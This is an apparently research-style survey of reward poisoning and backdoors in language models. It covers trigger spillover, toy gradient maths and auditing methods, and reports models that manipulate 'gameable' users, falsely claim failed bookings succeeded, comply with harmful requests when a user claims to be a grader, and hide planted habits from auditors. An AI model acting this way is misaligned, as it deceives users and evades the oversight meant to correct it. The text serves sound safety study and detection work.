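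The models retained some ability to do maths after biased training. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that one juice box cost $2 more than another, which was option D, but then chose A. A strict check for the right number in the reasoning found this mismatch in 19% of the model's test answers. A language model used to judge whether the reasoning supported the right solution found it in 66%. These estimates differ widely, but both are far higher than those after unbiased training.

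### The shortcut on other subjects

To test whether the models also favoured answer A outside maths, Mishra and colleagues gave them 50 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The questions covered biology, chemistry, computer science, formal logic and management, and none of the models had trained on them. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A on 72% to 80% of these questions after biased training, compared with 24% to 32% after unbiased training. One run of Qwen2.5-3B chose A 82% of the time, up from 34%, and one run of Llama-3.2-3B reached 74%.

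The unbiased runs provide the clean baseline needed for the spillover ratio. This experiment has no trigger, but maths questions, where the exploit was rewarded, can stand in for prompts with the trigger, and MMLU questions for prompts without it. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, choices of A rose by 66 percentage points on maths and 50 on MMLU, a ratio of about 0.76. With only 50 questions, the exact ratio is uncertain, and Mishra and colleagues treat the test as evidence of the effect's direction rather than its size. Still, a 50-point rise is much too large to be explained by chance in which questions were chosen.

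They also asked the models to help choose between two careers, "earning money by killing people" and honest work, and sampled 50 answers from each model. When killing was option A, the biased Qwen2.5-1.5B chose it 84% of the time. When they swapped the two options without changing their wording, it never chose killing. The swap shows that the model was following the letter, because a model that had come to prefer violence would have chosen killing in either position.

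Mishra and colleagues call this a case study of a single prompt and don't draw conclusions about the models' values. Sampling the prompt 50 times gives a good estimate for that question but little information about others. The effect was also much smaller in other models. Qwen2.5-3B went from 4% to 26%, and most of the larger models stayed near zero.

### What recovery training left behind

Next, Mishra and colleagues trained the biased models for another 200 steps on maths questions with shuffled answers, so always choosing A now earned the correctness reward only about a quarter of the time. On maths, some models went back to behaving almost like their unbiased counterparts, while others kept choosing A too often.

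The habit persisted more on subjects that the recovery training didn't cover. Two of the Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the MMLU questions, at least as often as after biased training. Two runs of Llama-3.2-3B remained at 76% and 72%. On the career question, Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose killing 70% of the time when it was option A.

Recovery training penalised the habit only on maths, which may have turned a general habit into a conditional one in some models. A developer who tested such a model only on maths would think the problem was fixed. Clean PPO did better against Sanderson and colleagues' jailbreak backdoor, but there it penalised harmful compliance on requests that matched the triggered ones except for the trigger, whereas a biology question is quite different from a maths problem.

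### A minority of users who reward harm

Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training, on ratings from simulated users. In their main setting, the model played a therapist for people with problems such as gambling, drug use or violent anger. Another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10.

In each round, the researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model on these with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a relative of DPO that uses single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs. They then collected new conversations with the updated model for the next round, continuing until the ratings stopped rising.

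When every user wanted encouragement and rated it highly, the model learned within a few rounds to give it. It told one gambler, a pharmacist, that her plan to take medication from work and sell it was "a clever one". The same training made Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters behave harmfully.

The more relevant experiment mixed two kinds of user. Users whom Williams and colleagues call "gameable" rated encouragement highly, while the others preferred responsible advice. Before each reply, the model saw notes that described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to behave appropriately with everyone else.

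That 2% may have had more influence than its size suggests. The algorithm, as the researchers describe it, picks the top sixteenth (6.25%) of all conversations in a round. If the most highly rated replies were mostly harmful ones to gameable users, those users could have supplied up to about a third of the positive examples. The team's online post about the work, also titled *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, reports that gameable users received almost the same amount of harmful behaviour whatever their share, and suggests that the absolute number of such examples probably matters more than the fraction.

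The notes worked much like a trigger. A model trained with 10% gameable users advised against methamphetamine when the prompt contained no notes. It recommended the drug when the researchers added two lines describing the user as dependent on the therapist and likely to treat its words as absolute truth. It behaved safely again when the notes were typical of the other users.

Even slight spillover would have mattered in this experiment, because when 2% of users are gameable, the others outnumber them 49 to 1. A spillover ratio of 0.02 would then produce about as many harmful conversations with ordinary users as with the intended targets. Williams and colleagues report normal behaviour with ordinary users, but a ratio that low would be hard to distinguish from zero without a large sample.

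### Weaker and stranger cues

It would be natural to suspect that "gullible" was simply too big a hint. Williams and colleagues therefore changed what distinguished the two groups, this time with half of the users gameable:

| Difference between the two groups | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Favourite colour, red or blue, in the notes | Targeted the "red" users, faster than with the gullible users |
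| Fairly clear differences in the first message, no notes | Also learned faster than with the gullible users |
| Subtle differences in the first message, no notes | Struggled after one message, but had no trouble after two |
| No difference at the start | Harmful in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others |

The colour result shows that the cue didn't need to be meaningfully related to the behaviour. Williams and colleagues suspect that the word "gullible" may even have slowed learning by making the safety-trained model more careful at first.

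In the last row, the model could identify a user only from what they wrote later in the conversation, and it often guessed wrong. If harmful replies were close to zero before training, roughly as the researchers describe the starting model in this setting, the spillover ratio is 20/75, or about 0.27. Here the model had a condition worth learning but could not always tell whether it applied, whereas the trigger in the "How" experiment was always visible. The researchers expect the two percentages to depend on the share of gameable users, since encouraging an unidentified user is more likely to earn a reward when more users want encouragement.

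When all users rewarded the exploit, it spread further. Models trained that way behaved harmfully on kinds of problems left out of their training, and sometimes on different tasks. One had learned to nudge undecided users towards risky choices, such as taking up smoking or skipping medication. When tested as a booking assistant, it consistently lied, saying that failed bookings had gone through.

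Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect this behaviour. Even when all users in training had been gameable, the scores often didn't change, and with 2% gameable users they were no different from the starting model's. These tests contain no notes about a gullible user, so they measure the model only in the condition where it had learned to behave well.

### Safety training and larger models

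A follow-up from April 2026 repeated three of the settings (therapy, advice on a first risky step, and political questions), using GRPO to train 11 instruction-tuned models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were gameable. A judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 for how strongly it encouraged the harmful behaviour or, on political questions, endorsed the user's politics. The main measure was the gap between the average scores for gameable and ordinary users, which can't show whether answers to ordinary users also became more harmful.

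All three settings produced gaps in how models treated the two groups, but the effect of model size varied. In therapy, larger models treated the groups more alike, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and the largest gap reached in training. In advice and politics, larger models had larger gaps, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.72.

The type of cue partly explains this reversal. In the therapy setting, the prompt included notes saying that a user was easily persuaded, and larger models tended to respond with caution. In the advice setting, a model had to detect that a user was seeking approval, and larger models were better at detecting and exploiting this. When the researchers recast the adviser as a therapist, larger models no longer had larger gaps. When they also added explicit notes and removed the difference in writing style, the pattern was close to the one in the therapy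 setting.

As in the jailbreak experiments, safety training helped because the model seldom wrote a harmful answer that could be reinforced. Two 7-billion-parameter models without that training developed large gaps in therapy, while safety-trained models of the same size showed little or no harmful targeting. This protection disappeared when training used answers the model had not written itself. It was also hard to predict, as three Qwen models that started with no gap had very different gaps after training.

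### Why one exploit spread and the other mostly didn't

The option-A models had no condition to learn. Every training question was about maths and A was always right, so "choose A on maths questions" and "choose A whenever there are four options" earned the same reward. The broader rule is at least as simple, and it also covers MMLU questions, which have the same format. In the therapy experiments, by contrast, the notes divided the users into two groups, and the same reply earned a high rating from one group and a low rating from the other.

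The 20% leak without a visible cue suggests that having one made this separation easier. But visibility can't be enough, since OpenAI's goblins spread despite a conspicuous prompt. Penalties from other users seem to matter more. Misleading behaviour carried over from advice to bookings when every user in training had rewarded it, whereas in the mixed therapy experiments, users who disliked encouragement penalised the model for giving it to them.

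The therapy model began as a safe model, so its earlier safety training could have produced the same restraint with ordinary users. The follow-up suggests that this is not the only explanation. Its two models without safety training had much less of a habit of refusing, yet they still learned to treat the two groups differently, presumably because of the ratings.

The penalty also has to apply to the prompts that elicit the bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary harmlessness data into training, up to 75% of the total, which improved scores on the public tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Ordinary harmlessness prompts don't include notes about a gullible user, so a model can answer them harmlessly and still encourage the users who want encouragement. Recovery training on maths had the same limitation when it left the preference for A in place on other subjects.

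Training time probably explains less. Both exploits appeared quickly in susceptible models, and the therapy models still treated the two groups differently even after training until the ratings levelled off. Time could matter more for the repair, because 200 steps may have been too few to remove the preference for A on MMLU.

Besides their cues and penalties, the experiments differ in the behaviour they reward. Any model can easily answer A, while encouraging drug use goes against a safety-trained model's habits. A cleaner comparison would use the same exploit in both conditions. For instance, the right answer could be placed at A when the prompt mentions a favourite colour of red and shuffled otherwise. Testing the model on MMLU with and without the colour would then show whether the penalty on maths questions without it was enough to stop the habit of answering A from spreading.

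## Why a conditional reward can change behaviour everywhere

The spread of the option-A habit is easy to explain, because nothing in those models' training limited it to certain prompts. The "How" experiment and OpenAI's goblins are harder to explain, because the reward did differ between one kind of prompt and the rest. In theory, the models should have learned exactly that distinction.

Written out in full, the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective is:

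$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities for each prompt so that they add up to 1. To see that no policy does better, solve the formula for $r$ and put the result back into the objective. For a single prompt, the objective becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

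The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise.

The ideal solution for one prompt doesn't depend on the rewards for another. So if the answers to prompts without the trigger change, either the rewards for those prompts changed too or training did not reach the ideal solution.

### A policy with two adjustable numbers

The very small model below illustrates how training can fall short. It is invented and doesn't come from any of the studies.

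Suppose a policy can give only a long or a short answer. If $p$ is the probability of a long one, its log-odds are $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, which is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about 4.6 at 99%. Let the policy compute them as

$$z = a + b\,s\,t$$

where $t$ is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. Training can adjust $a$, which affects every prompt, and $b$, which affects only triggered ones and starts at zero. The fixed number $s$ is the strength of the cue, meaning how much the trigger changes the policy's internal state compared with what all prompts have in common.

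A long answer earns 1 on triggered prompts. All other answers earn 0, so the reward is perfectly conditional. If a share $f$ of the training prompts has the trigger, the expected reward rises with $a$ at the rate $f\,p(1-p)$ and with $b$ at the rate $s\,f\,p(1-p)$. Plain gradient ascent moves each parameter in proportion to its rate. With a step size of $\eta$, the first update changes the log-odds by

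$$\Delta z_{\text{no trigger}} = \eta f\,p(1-p), \qquad \Delta z_{\text{trigger}} = (1+s^2)\,\eta f\,p(1-p)$$

The spillover ratio in log-odds is therefore $1/(1+s^2)$, which is 0.5 for a cue of strength 1 and 0.1 for a cue of strength 3. The untriggered prompts contributed nothing to this update, since both kinds of answer earned the same reward on them. Their answers changed because $a$ affects answers to all prompts, so rewarding long answers on triggered prompts changed it too.

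Without a KL penalty, later updates divide the credit in the same way, so the ratio stays the same. When the share of long answers on triggered prompts has risen from 50% to 98%, the share on untriggered prompts has reached 88% with a cue of strength 1 and 60% with a cue of strength 3. If training continues long enough, nearly every answer will be long.

The amount of spillover also depends on the optimiser. Most developers use Adam or one of its variants, which rescale the update for each parameter separately. On the first step, these optimisers change $a$ and $b$ by about the same amount, which gives a ratio of $1/(1+s)$. This is more spillover than plain gradient ascent produces when the cue is strong (0.25 instead of 0.1 at strength 3), but less when the cue is weak.

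### What holds the other answers in place

The KL penalty eventually removes the spillover. At the optimum, $a$ is back at its starting value and $b$ has grown enough to raise the triggered log-odds by $1/\beta$. This is possible with any nonzero cue strength.

Early in training, though, the penalty has almost no effect. Its pull on the untriggered log-odds is proportional to how far they have already moved, so it is zero on the first update. In a numerical solution of the equations with a cue of strength 1, a trigger in 20% of prompts, $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting share of 50%, the untriggered share of long answers climbs to about 69%, by which time the triggered share is close to 90%. The untriggered share then falls slowly and is still about 54% after ten times as many updates. A developer who stops when the reward levels off would stop somewhere between those two points.

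An opposing reward acts sooner. Suppose a long answer is penalised by 0.25 on the other 80% of prompts. The push on $a$ from triggered prompts is $0.2 \times 1$ and the push from the rest is $-0.8 \times 0.25$, so the two cancel on the first update. In general, if a fraction $f$ of prompts contain the trigger, the penalty needed to cancel the push is $f/(1-f)$ times the bonus. For a trigger that appears in 1% of prompts, that is about 0.01, so an ordinary reward that only slightly disfavours the attacker's behaviour can confine it to a rare trigger. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, roughly 16% of the test questions began with "How". If that share also held in training, the penalty would have had to be about 0.19 times the bonus.

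The pushes cancel exactly only on the first update. Later updates depend on how common the behaviour was at the start, because the pushes are also proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is tiny for a behaviour the policy rarely shows. If long answers start at 0.7% on all prompts, the reward soon makes them more common with the trigger. The push from triggered prompts then outgrows the opposing one and makes long answers more common without the trigger too. With a cue of strength 1, the untriggered share peaks at about 9%, when the triggered share is about 90%. By then there are enough untriggered long answers for the penalty to bring their share back down. An opposing reward can therefore produce a clean backdoor by the end of training, even if the behaviour leaks noticeably into untriggered prompts partway through.

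### The same sum in a real network

An update to a language model with billions of parameters affects other prompts in the same general way as in the toy model. Kim and Choi write the effect of a single GRPO step on a question that the model isn't being trained on as a sum over the answers in the training batch. Each answer contributes its advantage (how far its score is above or below that of the policy's other attempts) times the overlap between the change that makes this answer more probable and the change that moves the response to the other question. In the toy model, a triggered prompt has an overlap of $1+s^2$ with itself and 1 with an untriggered prompt, and these two values give the ratio.

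Their own experiment has no trigger, but it shows that such overlaps can carry a preference between quite different tasks. A judge that favoured one animal scored lists of made-up words or numbers. In 17 of 46 usable set-ups, the model's preference on separate questions moved towards that animal, compared with a run whose judge favoured another. The shifts were small. A typical one changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, and only two set-ups showed any change in which animal the model chose when it answered freely.

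Kim and Choi then removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges disagreed. In both set-ups where they tried this, the transfer disappeared even though the policy moved just as far from its starting point. So the scores on the lists caused the shift elsewhere, rather than training in general.

Kim and Choi also found that a calculation from the start of training soon becomes inaccurate, because the overlaps change as the model changes, and in some set-ups even reverse direction. When the researchers recalculated the overlaps at saved checkpoints and used the optimiser's actual updates, they got the direction of the next change right in 59 of 60 intervals. For a real model, $1/(1+s^2)$ is therefore at best a guide to the first few updates.

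### Telling a reward leak from a policy leak

On prompts without the trigger, a reward leak is a bonus for the attacker's behaviour, while a policy leak is a change in behaviour that the reward doesn't favour. Better training removes a policy leak but makes a reward leak worse. Suppose the poisoned reward model adds $b_1$ to the score of a long answer when the trigger is present and $b_0$ when it is absent. At the exact solution, the log-odds of a long answer rise by $b_1/\beta$ with the trigger and $b_0/\beta$ without it, so the spillover ratio is $b_0/b_1$ however distinctive the trigger is.

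Even a tiny $b_0$ can matter, for the same reason that a small bonus could have produced the exclamation marks. With $\beta$ at 0.01, a $b_0$ of 0.05 raises the share of untriggered answers showing a behaviour from 1% to 60%, though it raises the predicted preference for an answer showing that behaviour over an otherwise equal one only from 50% to 51%.

A researcher can look for a reward leak by taking prompts without the trigger, writing pairs of answers that differ only in the behaviour, and scoring them with both the poisoned and the clean reward model. If the average gap between paired answers is larger under the poisoned model than under the clean one, the difference between the two gaps is an estimate of $b_0$.

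To check for a policy leak, the researcher collects answers to untriggered prompts from the poisoned policy and the clean baseline, then scores both sets with the poisoned reward model. If the changed answers score no higher than the baseline's, the reward does not explain the change and the leak is in the policy. If they score higher, the policy may simply be doing what the reward encourages.

Hahm and colleagues came closest to the first check with their matched pairs. Their reward model preferred the keyword "AI" on most prompts, including most of those without "can you", so the reward itself had leaked. In OpenAI's case, the Nerdy reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, which suggests that the behaviour spread through the policy or through the reuse of its answers as training data. Wang and colleagues ran neither check, so the leak in the "How" experiment could have come from the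 reward or the policy. Under DPO, the policy's own probabilities serve as the reward, so the distinction disappears, and the *PoisonBench* results can't be divided this way.

### Where the toy model fits badly

Both the exact solution and the toy model work in log-odds, while the studies report percentages. Converting some of the earlier results changes how they look:

| Result | Ratio in percentage points | Ratio in log-odds |
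|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers after random label flips on "How" questions | 1.4 | 0.56 |
| Choosing option A, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Mentions of Starbucks, Llama-2-13b | 0.64 | 0.92 |

Measured in log-odds, the first result no longer contradicts the toy model, which can't produce a ratio above 1. Harmful answers to "How" questions started from a much lower rate, and going from 1.87% to 9.70% is a larger change in log-odds than going from 8.49% to 19.60%. For the Starbucks result, switching to log-odds raises the ratio. Llama-2-13b went from about 0.04% to 16% without the trigger and to 25% with it, so the trigger added very little to the change in log-odds.

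The goblin case fits the toy model poorly. Mentions of goblins grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, which implies a log-odds ratio close to 1 and a cue strength close to 0, even though the prompt was so distinctive. Perhaps a cue that any reader would notice can still have little effect on the part of the network that produces a particular word. Or the reused answers may have caused most of the growth, an effect the toy model doesn't include.

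In *PoisonBench*, Llama-2-7b hardly leaked under the conditions that made Llama-2-13b leak, so $s$ depends on more than the trigger. The toy model can't predict which of the two will leak. It also has only one behaviour, so it can't describe those of Rando and Tramèr's policies that replaced refusals with three dots.

It better explains why clean training can remove a backdoor. Updates from untriggered prompts change only $a$, but $a$ also contributes fully when the trigger is present, so the triggered answers change by the same amount. Sanderson and colleagues found that clean PPO removed harmful compliance on triggered prompts, even though its training prompts never contained the trigger. Clean DPO did the same in Qwen3 1.7B, even after they had poisoned 4% of the refusals in the fine-tuning data.

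### Broad solutions and narrow ones

Many different changes to $a$ and $b$ raise the toy policy's triggered log-odds by a given amount $v$. The narrow solution leaves $a$ alone and sets $b$ to $v/s$, so the squared size of the parameter change is $v^2/s^2$. Gradient ascent reaches a broad solution that changes both $a$ and $b$, with a squared size of $v^2/(1+s^2)$, the smallest that works. The narrow solution's squared size is only 11% larger than the broad one's when the cue has strength 3, but ten times as large when the cue has strength 1/3. Unless something else favours the narrow solution, training will reach the broad one first.

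Research on emergent misalignment raises the same issue in real models. In emergent misalignment, a model trained by supervised fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, begins to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that this broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment limited to the subject of the training data, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026).

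Fine-tuning can change behaviour broadly but affect some prompts more than others. Li and colleagues fine-tuned six models on bad advice or insecure code, in 12 combinations, and tested them on 822 prompts from real chatbot users. Before fine-tuning, they had measured each prompt's distance from the centre of the training data in the model's internal representation. The farther away a prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. This figure somewhat overstates how well distance predicts harm, because they grouped prompts of similar distance before averaging and reported the best-performing layer of each model. But the original models showed almost no such relationship (−0.07), so fine-tuning produced most of it.

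This suggests that a leaky backdoor should change the model's behaviour most on the untriggered prompts that are most similar to the triggered ones, such as reworded "How" questions.

What makes the narrow solution win is the question behind the experiment by Clarke and colleagues with German answers for a user called Michael. The regression they use to explain it is a ridge regression, a linear model that penalises large coefficients. Its two inputs stand for the task and the trigger. On chat prompts that contain the trigger but not the task, the student shows a fraction $L$ of the trait:

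$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{k_{\text{trigger}}}{n_p} + \dfrac{k_{\text{trigger}}}{k_{\text{task}} + q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ runs from 0 for clean data unrelated to the poisoned task to 1 for clean data that matches it. The two constants set how strongly the penalty resists crediting each input. Because a name is a small part of a prompt, Clarke and colleagues make the penalty resist crediting the task much less than crediting the trigger, using illustrative values of 50 for $k_{\text{task}}$ and 1,500 for $k_{\text{trigger}}$.

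With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, $L$ is about 0.03. Nearly all the credit goes to the task of continuing number lists, so it has no effect when someone asks for a short story. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples shifts the credit to the name and raises $L$ to 0.76, while adding 100,000 unrelated examples leaves $L$ at 0.03. In the real experiment, adding matching clean examples raised the result from 0% to 72%, and replacing them with general instructions brought it back to 0%. However, with enough poisoned examples, one of the two models learned the backdoor without any clean data, which the formula doesn't predict.

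The same contrast that strengthens a backdoor also limits it to fewer prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that mixing ordinary data into harmful data can produce a model that misbehaves only when a prompt resembles the harmful data.

The choice of optimiser also mattered. When Clarke and colleagues taught a model to adopt a nineteenth-century manner for users called Michael, plain gradient descent instilled the manner without tying it to the name, while AdamW tied it to the name. The toy model predicts a difference in this direction for a weak cue, but one experiment with a name as the trigger is limited evidence.

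All of these results come from supervised fine-tuning, so applying them to a poisoned reward is an inference. PPO and GRPO give the policy no clean answers to copy, so it learns to avoid a behaviour on prompts without the trigger only if it sometimes shows that behaviour there and loses reward for it.

### A reward tied to a trigger by rule

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested this in *It's Just a Small Weapon* by training gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and a reward that depended on a trigger. They used an explicit rule to make the reward conditional. No one seems to have published the more realistic experiment, in which a judge has a hidden backdoor and researchers track the policy's answers to prompts without the trigger throughout training.

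In the main experiment, each harmful request appeared both as written and recast as a maths problem. A judge rated how fully each answer delivered what the user wanted. The model was rewarded by that rating for the maths version and penalised by it for the plain one. The judge saw the plain wording in both cases, so the recasting could not directly affect its ratings.

The share of harmful answers to 313 new requests in maths form rose from 8% to 82% after 60 steps and to 92% after 120. On the plain requests, it started at zero and barely moved. It rose somewhat when the researchers recast the requests as programming tasks, a form that never occurred in training.

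In a second experiment, the leak appeared during training and then almost disappeared. The trigger was an opening paragraph in which the user claimed to be one of the people grading the model. Before training, the model gave no harmful answers to the test requests, with or without this paragraph. Partway through, it gave harmful answers to up to a third of the requests without the paragraph. The spillover ratio at that peak was at least about a third, since the share of harmful answers with the paragraph can't exceed 100%. After 150 steps, the model gave harmful answers to 96% of requests with the paragraph and under 1% of requests without it, a ratio of about 0.01 or less.

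The toy model produces this rise and fall when a behaviour starts out rare and an opposing reward later reverses its increase. A reward leak can't explain it, because harmful answers without the paragraph lost reward throughout. That penalty has almost no effect until the model starts complying more often without the paragraph. Each step included 256 answers to harmful requests without the paragraph, so a policy that complies once in a thousand attempts would produce a penalised answer about once every four steps, whereas one that complies one time in ten would produce about 26 in every step.

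Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured the same dependence for rewards. They trained a small model against judges that wrongly accept certain empty answers, such as a lone bracket. They predicted which of these tricks a policy would exploit first by multiplying how often the starting policy produced each one by how often the judge accepted it. The trick with the highest product came first in all 12 of the main runs where any exploitation occurred, while the trick with the highest acceptance rate came first in only six. Before a trick's use rose sharply, it had typically been rewarded several hundred times. Lyu and colleagues didn't study penalties, but a penalty also can only act on behaviour the model produces.

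Borderline requests in the training mix, which sound dangerous but aren't, may also have caused the temporary leak. The model earned reward for helping with them whether or not the paragraph was there, which could have loosened its refusals in general. A control with the maths trigger makes this less likely. When Khursheed and colleagues replaced the triggered harmful requests with harmless ones and kept rewarding help with borderline requests, harmful answers to plain requests stayed rare. However, the models in that control had first been trained to follow a written set of rules, and the experiment with the grader's paragraph was run only once.

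The penalty also worked only on the kind of prompt it covered. Khursheed and colleagues gave their models simulated office jobs with chances to do harm, such as forwarding confidential documents to an outsider. These tasks didn't contain the maths trigger. After the conditional training, every model took harmful actions more often than before. Models from the control runs took them 6 to 11 percentage points less often than models rewarded for harmful answers in maths form, so the triggered reward seems to have caused much of the increase. Training had penalised compliance with plain harmful requests in a chat, and that compliance stayed rare, but training had included no office tasks.

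## What spillover does to the attack's stealth

Someone who tests a finished model sees its answers but not the rewards that shaped them. A clean backdoor changes nothing the tester can see until a prompt contains the trigger. Spillover makes the attack easier to detect, since any ordinary prompt may reveal part of the change. But it can also help the attacker, because longer, warmer or more flattering answers are familiar side effects of preference training. A tester who sees them on every kind of prompt has little reason to look for a trigger.

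Which effect matters more depends on whether the tester needs to notice a change, recognise it as an attack, or trace it to the data or grader responsible. Spillover makes a change much easier to notice, which only requires seeing that the model behaves differently from before or from other models. It helps less with recognising an attack, because the tester also has to rule out innocent explanations. A diffuse change may also be harder to trace than a narrow one.

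### How many answers it takes

If each answer independently has a probability $p$ of showing a behaviour, a tester who reads $n$ answers will miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. Suppose a clean model almost never mentions Starbucks, and spillover makes the name appear in 1.8% of answers to prompts without the trigger. Several leaks in *PoisonBench* were about this size, including Phi-2's for Starbucks (1.77 points). A tester who reads 100 answers has about a 16% chance of finding no mention, and needs to read 165 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. At 16.24%, the size of Llama-2-13b's leak, 17 answers give the same 95% chance, and the chance of finding no mention in 100 is about one in 50 million.

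A single mention of Starbucks in 100 answers may not alert the tester, though. At a rate of 1.8%, the tester has a 46% chance of seeing one mention or none.

Testing a few prompts repeatedly instead of many prompts once can also make the name easier to miss. Suppose the name appears in 18% of answers to a tenth of prompts, and never in answers to the rest. The overall rate is still 1.8%, and a tester who tries 100 randomly chosen prompts once each will still miss it 16% of the time. A tester who tries ten randomly chosen prompts ten times each will miss it 41% of the time.

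A tester can't detect a change in average length from a single answer. The "How" attack added about nine tokens to ordinary answers that had averaged 62. If we assume that answer lengths have a standard deviation of 40 tokens, a tester needs roughly 320 answers each from the poisoned model and a clean one for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Giving both models the same prompts would reduce that number. This test takes little effort for anyone who has a clean model to compare with.

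### What auditors notice, and what they make of it

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an auditor can find a planted habit. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 habits and further trained not to admit to it. An AI investigator then chatted with each model and made ten guesses at its habit.

Using only ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. It reliably identified flattery, self-promotion and attempts to build an emotional bond, all of which appear in ordinary replies. It rarely identified a habit of giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, which is in effect a backdoor with the user's employer as the trigger.

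The pattern has exceptions. The investigator identified a broad habit of deferring to users who are wrong in only 17 of 64 runs, apparently because a single message doesn't reliably bring it out. It identified a conditional habit, withholding information from users who might harm animals, in 60 of 64 runs. This suggests that a conditional habit can be easy to find if the condition is a natural thing to ask about.

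Sometimes the investigator had the evidence and still failed. One habit was to become drastically more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The investigator received summaries that described exactly this but mistook it for sycophancy.

The investigator had the advantage of knowing that each model was hiding something. Even a correct guess about the habit doesn't establish whether anyone planted it. A model could flatter users because of an attacker or because of a badly weighted reward, as happened with GPT-4o. Its testers felt that something was slightly off but did not flag sycophancy.

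There is more direct evidence that a trigger makes auditing harder. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a model to love a target, such as Ronald Reagan, and to answer ordinary instructions concisely. They removed every answer in which a filter detected the target or any fondness for it, then fine-tuned other models on the rest. When asked to name their favourites, models trained on the Reagan data often chose him. The attack succeeded 74% of the time with Llama-3.1-8B, and 0% of the time with a model trained on clean concise answers.

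Audits of the finished models sometimes detected the attack, but did worse when the researchers hid the preference behind a passphrase. The training data had a built-in innocent explanation, since its visible effect was shorter answers, as a developer would have expected.

Both studies planted the behaviour mainly by supervised fine-tuning. No one seems to have run a comparable audit on models with spillover from a poisoned reward.

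### Without a clean twin

A defender usually can't train the clean baseline that *PoisonBench*'s stealth score relies on, because that would require knowing which data to leave out.

For some behaviours this hardly matters. A tester can compare the model with almost any other language model and see that Starbucks does not belong in one answer out of six. A raised rate of harmful answers is harder to recognise. After the "How" attack, 14% of the model's answers to risky questions without the trigger were harmful, compared with 8.5% for the clean baseline. Without that baseline, a tester could mistake 14% for a good result, since clean training on the same data left OPT-6.7B with 41% harmful answers.

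The obvious substitute is an earlier version of the model. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users and had a language model describe and group the differences in their answers. They found undocumented changes in style between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. The increase in tables is nearly as large as Llama-2-13b's Starbucks leak, though there is no suggestion that anyone attacked Gemini. Ordinary revisions can evidently change a model's behaviour as much as a sizeable spillover does.

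In two other tests, a side effect was easier to see than the behaviour the model had learned, so a tester would have known that something had happened to the model but not what. After fine-tuning on risky financial advice, Qwen2.5-7B's average answer shrank from 496 tokens to 68, while the description of the model as giving harmful advice applied to only 3.4% of new prompts. A Gemma model fine-tuned to assume that its user was a woman wrote shorter and less detailed answers. The comparison picked up that decline but missed the assumption completely.

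Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, added a statistical check. One language model proposes a difference, and another uses that description to judge new answers that aren't labelled with the model that wrote them. They kept only descriptions that separated the two models better than chance, after correcting for the number they had tried. They gave a model 36 personas, one at a time, and recovered each one in all four runs, using prompts about other subjects. But those personas came from explicit instructions and were probably much stronger than a drift of nine tokens.

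The same method validated about 108 of 135 proposed differences between Llama-3.1-8B and a version trained on another model's written reasoning. A developer who used it on a poisoned model would probably get a long list of real differences that included the spillover, but most of them would be harmless.

### Checks that miss the change and checks that could catch it

Accuracy on clean pairs, the standard test of a reward model, barely changed under the brand-mention attacks by Baumgärtner and colleagues. Average reward can also fail to reveal a change in behaviour, as happened when heavily poisoned policies began to reply "..." to harmful requests.

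A test limited to the targeted behaviour, like *PoisonBench*'s stealth score, misses every other change. Detection is even harder for a defender, who has to choose tests without knowing the target.

A tester who doesn't know the target can collect 1,000 answers to ordinary prompts, count every company, person and organisation named in them, and compare the counts with those from an earlier model. At a rate of 1.8%, Starbucks would appear in about 18 answers, compared with fewer than one at the clean Llama-2-13b's rate. That gap would stand out even among thousands of other names, but it wouldn't prove an attack, since clean training can shift brand mentions too.

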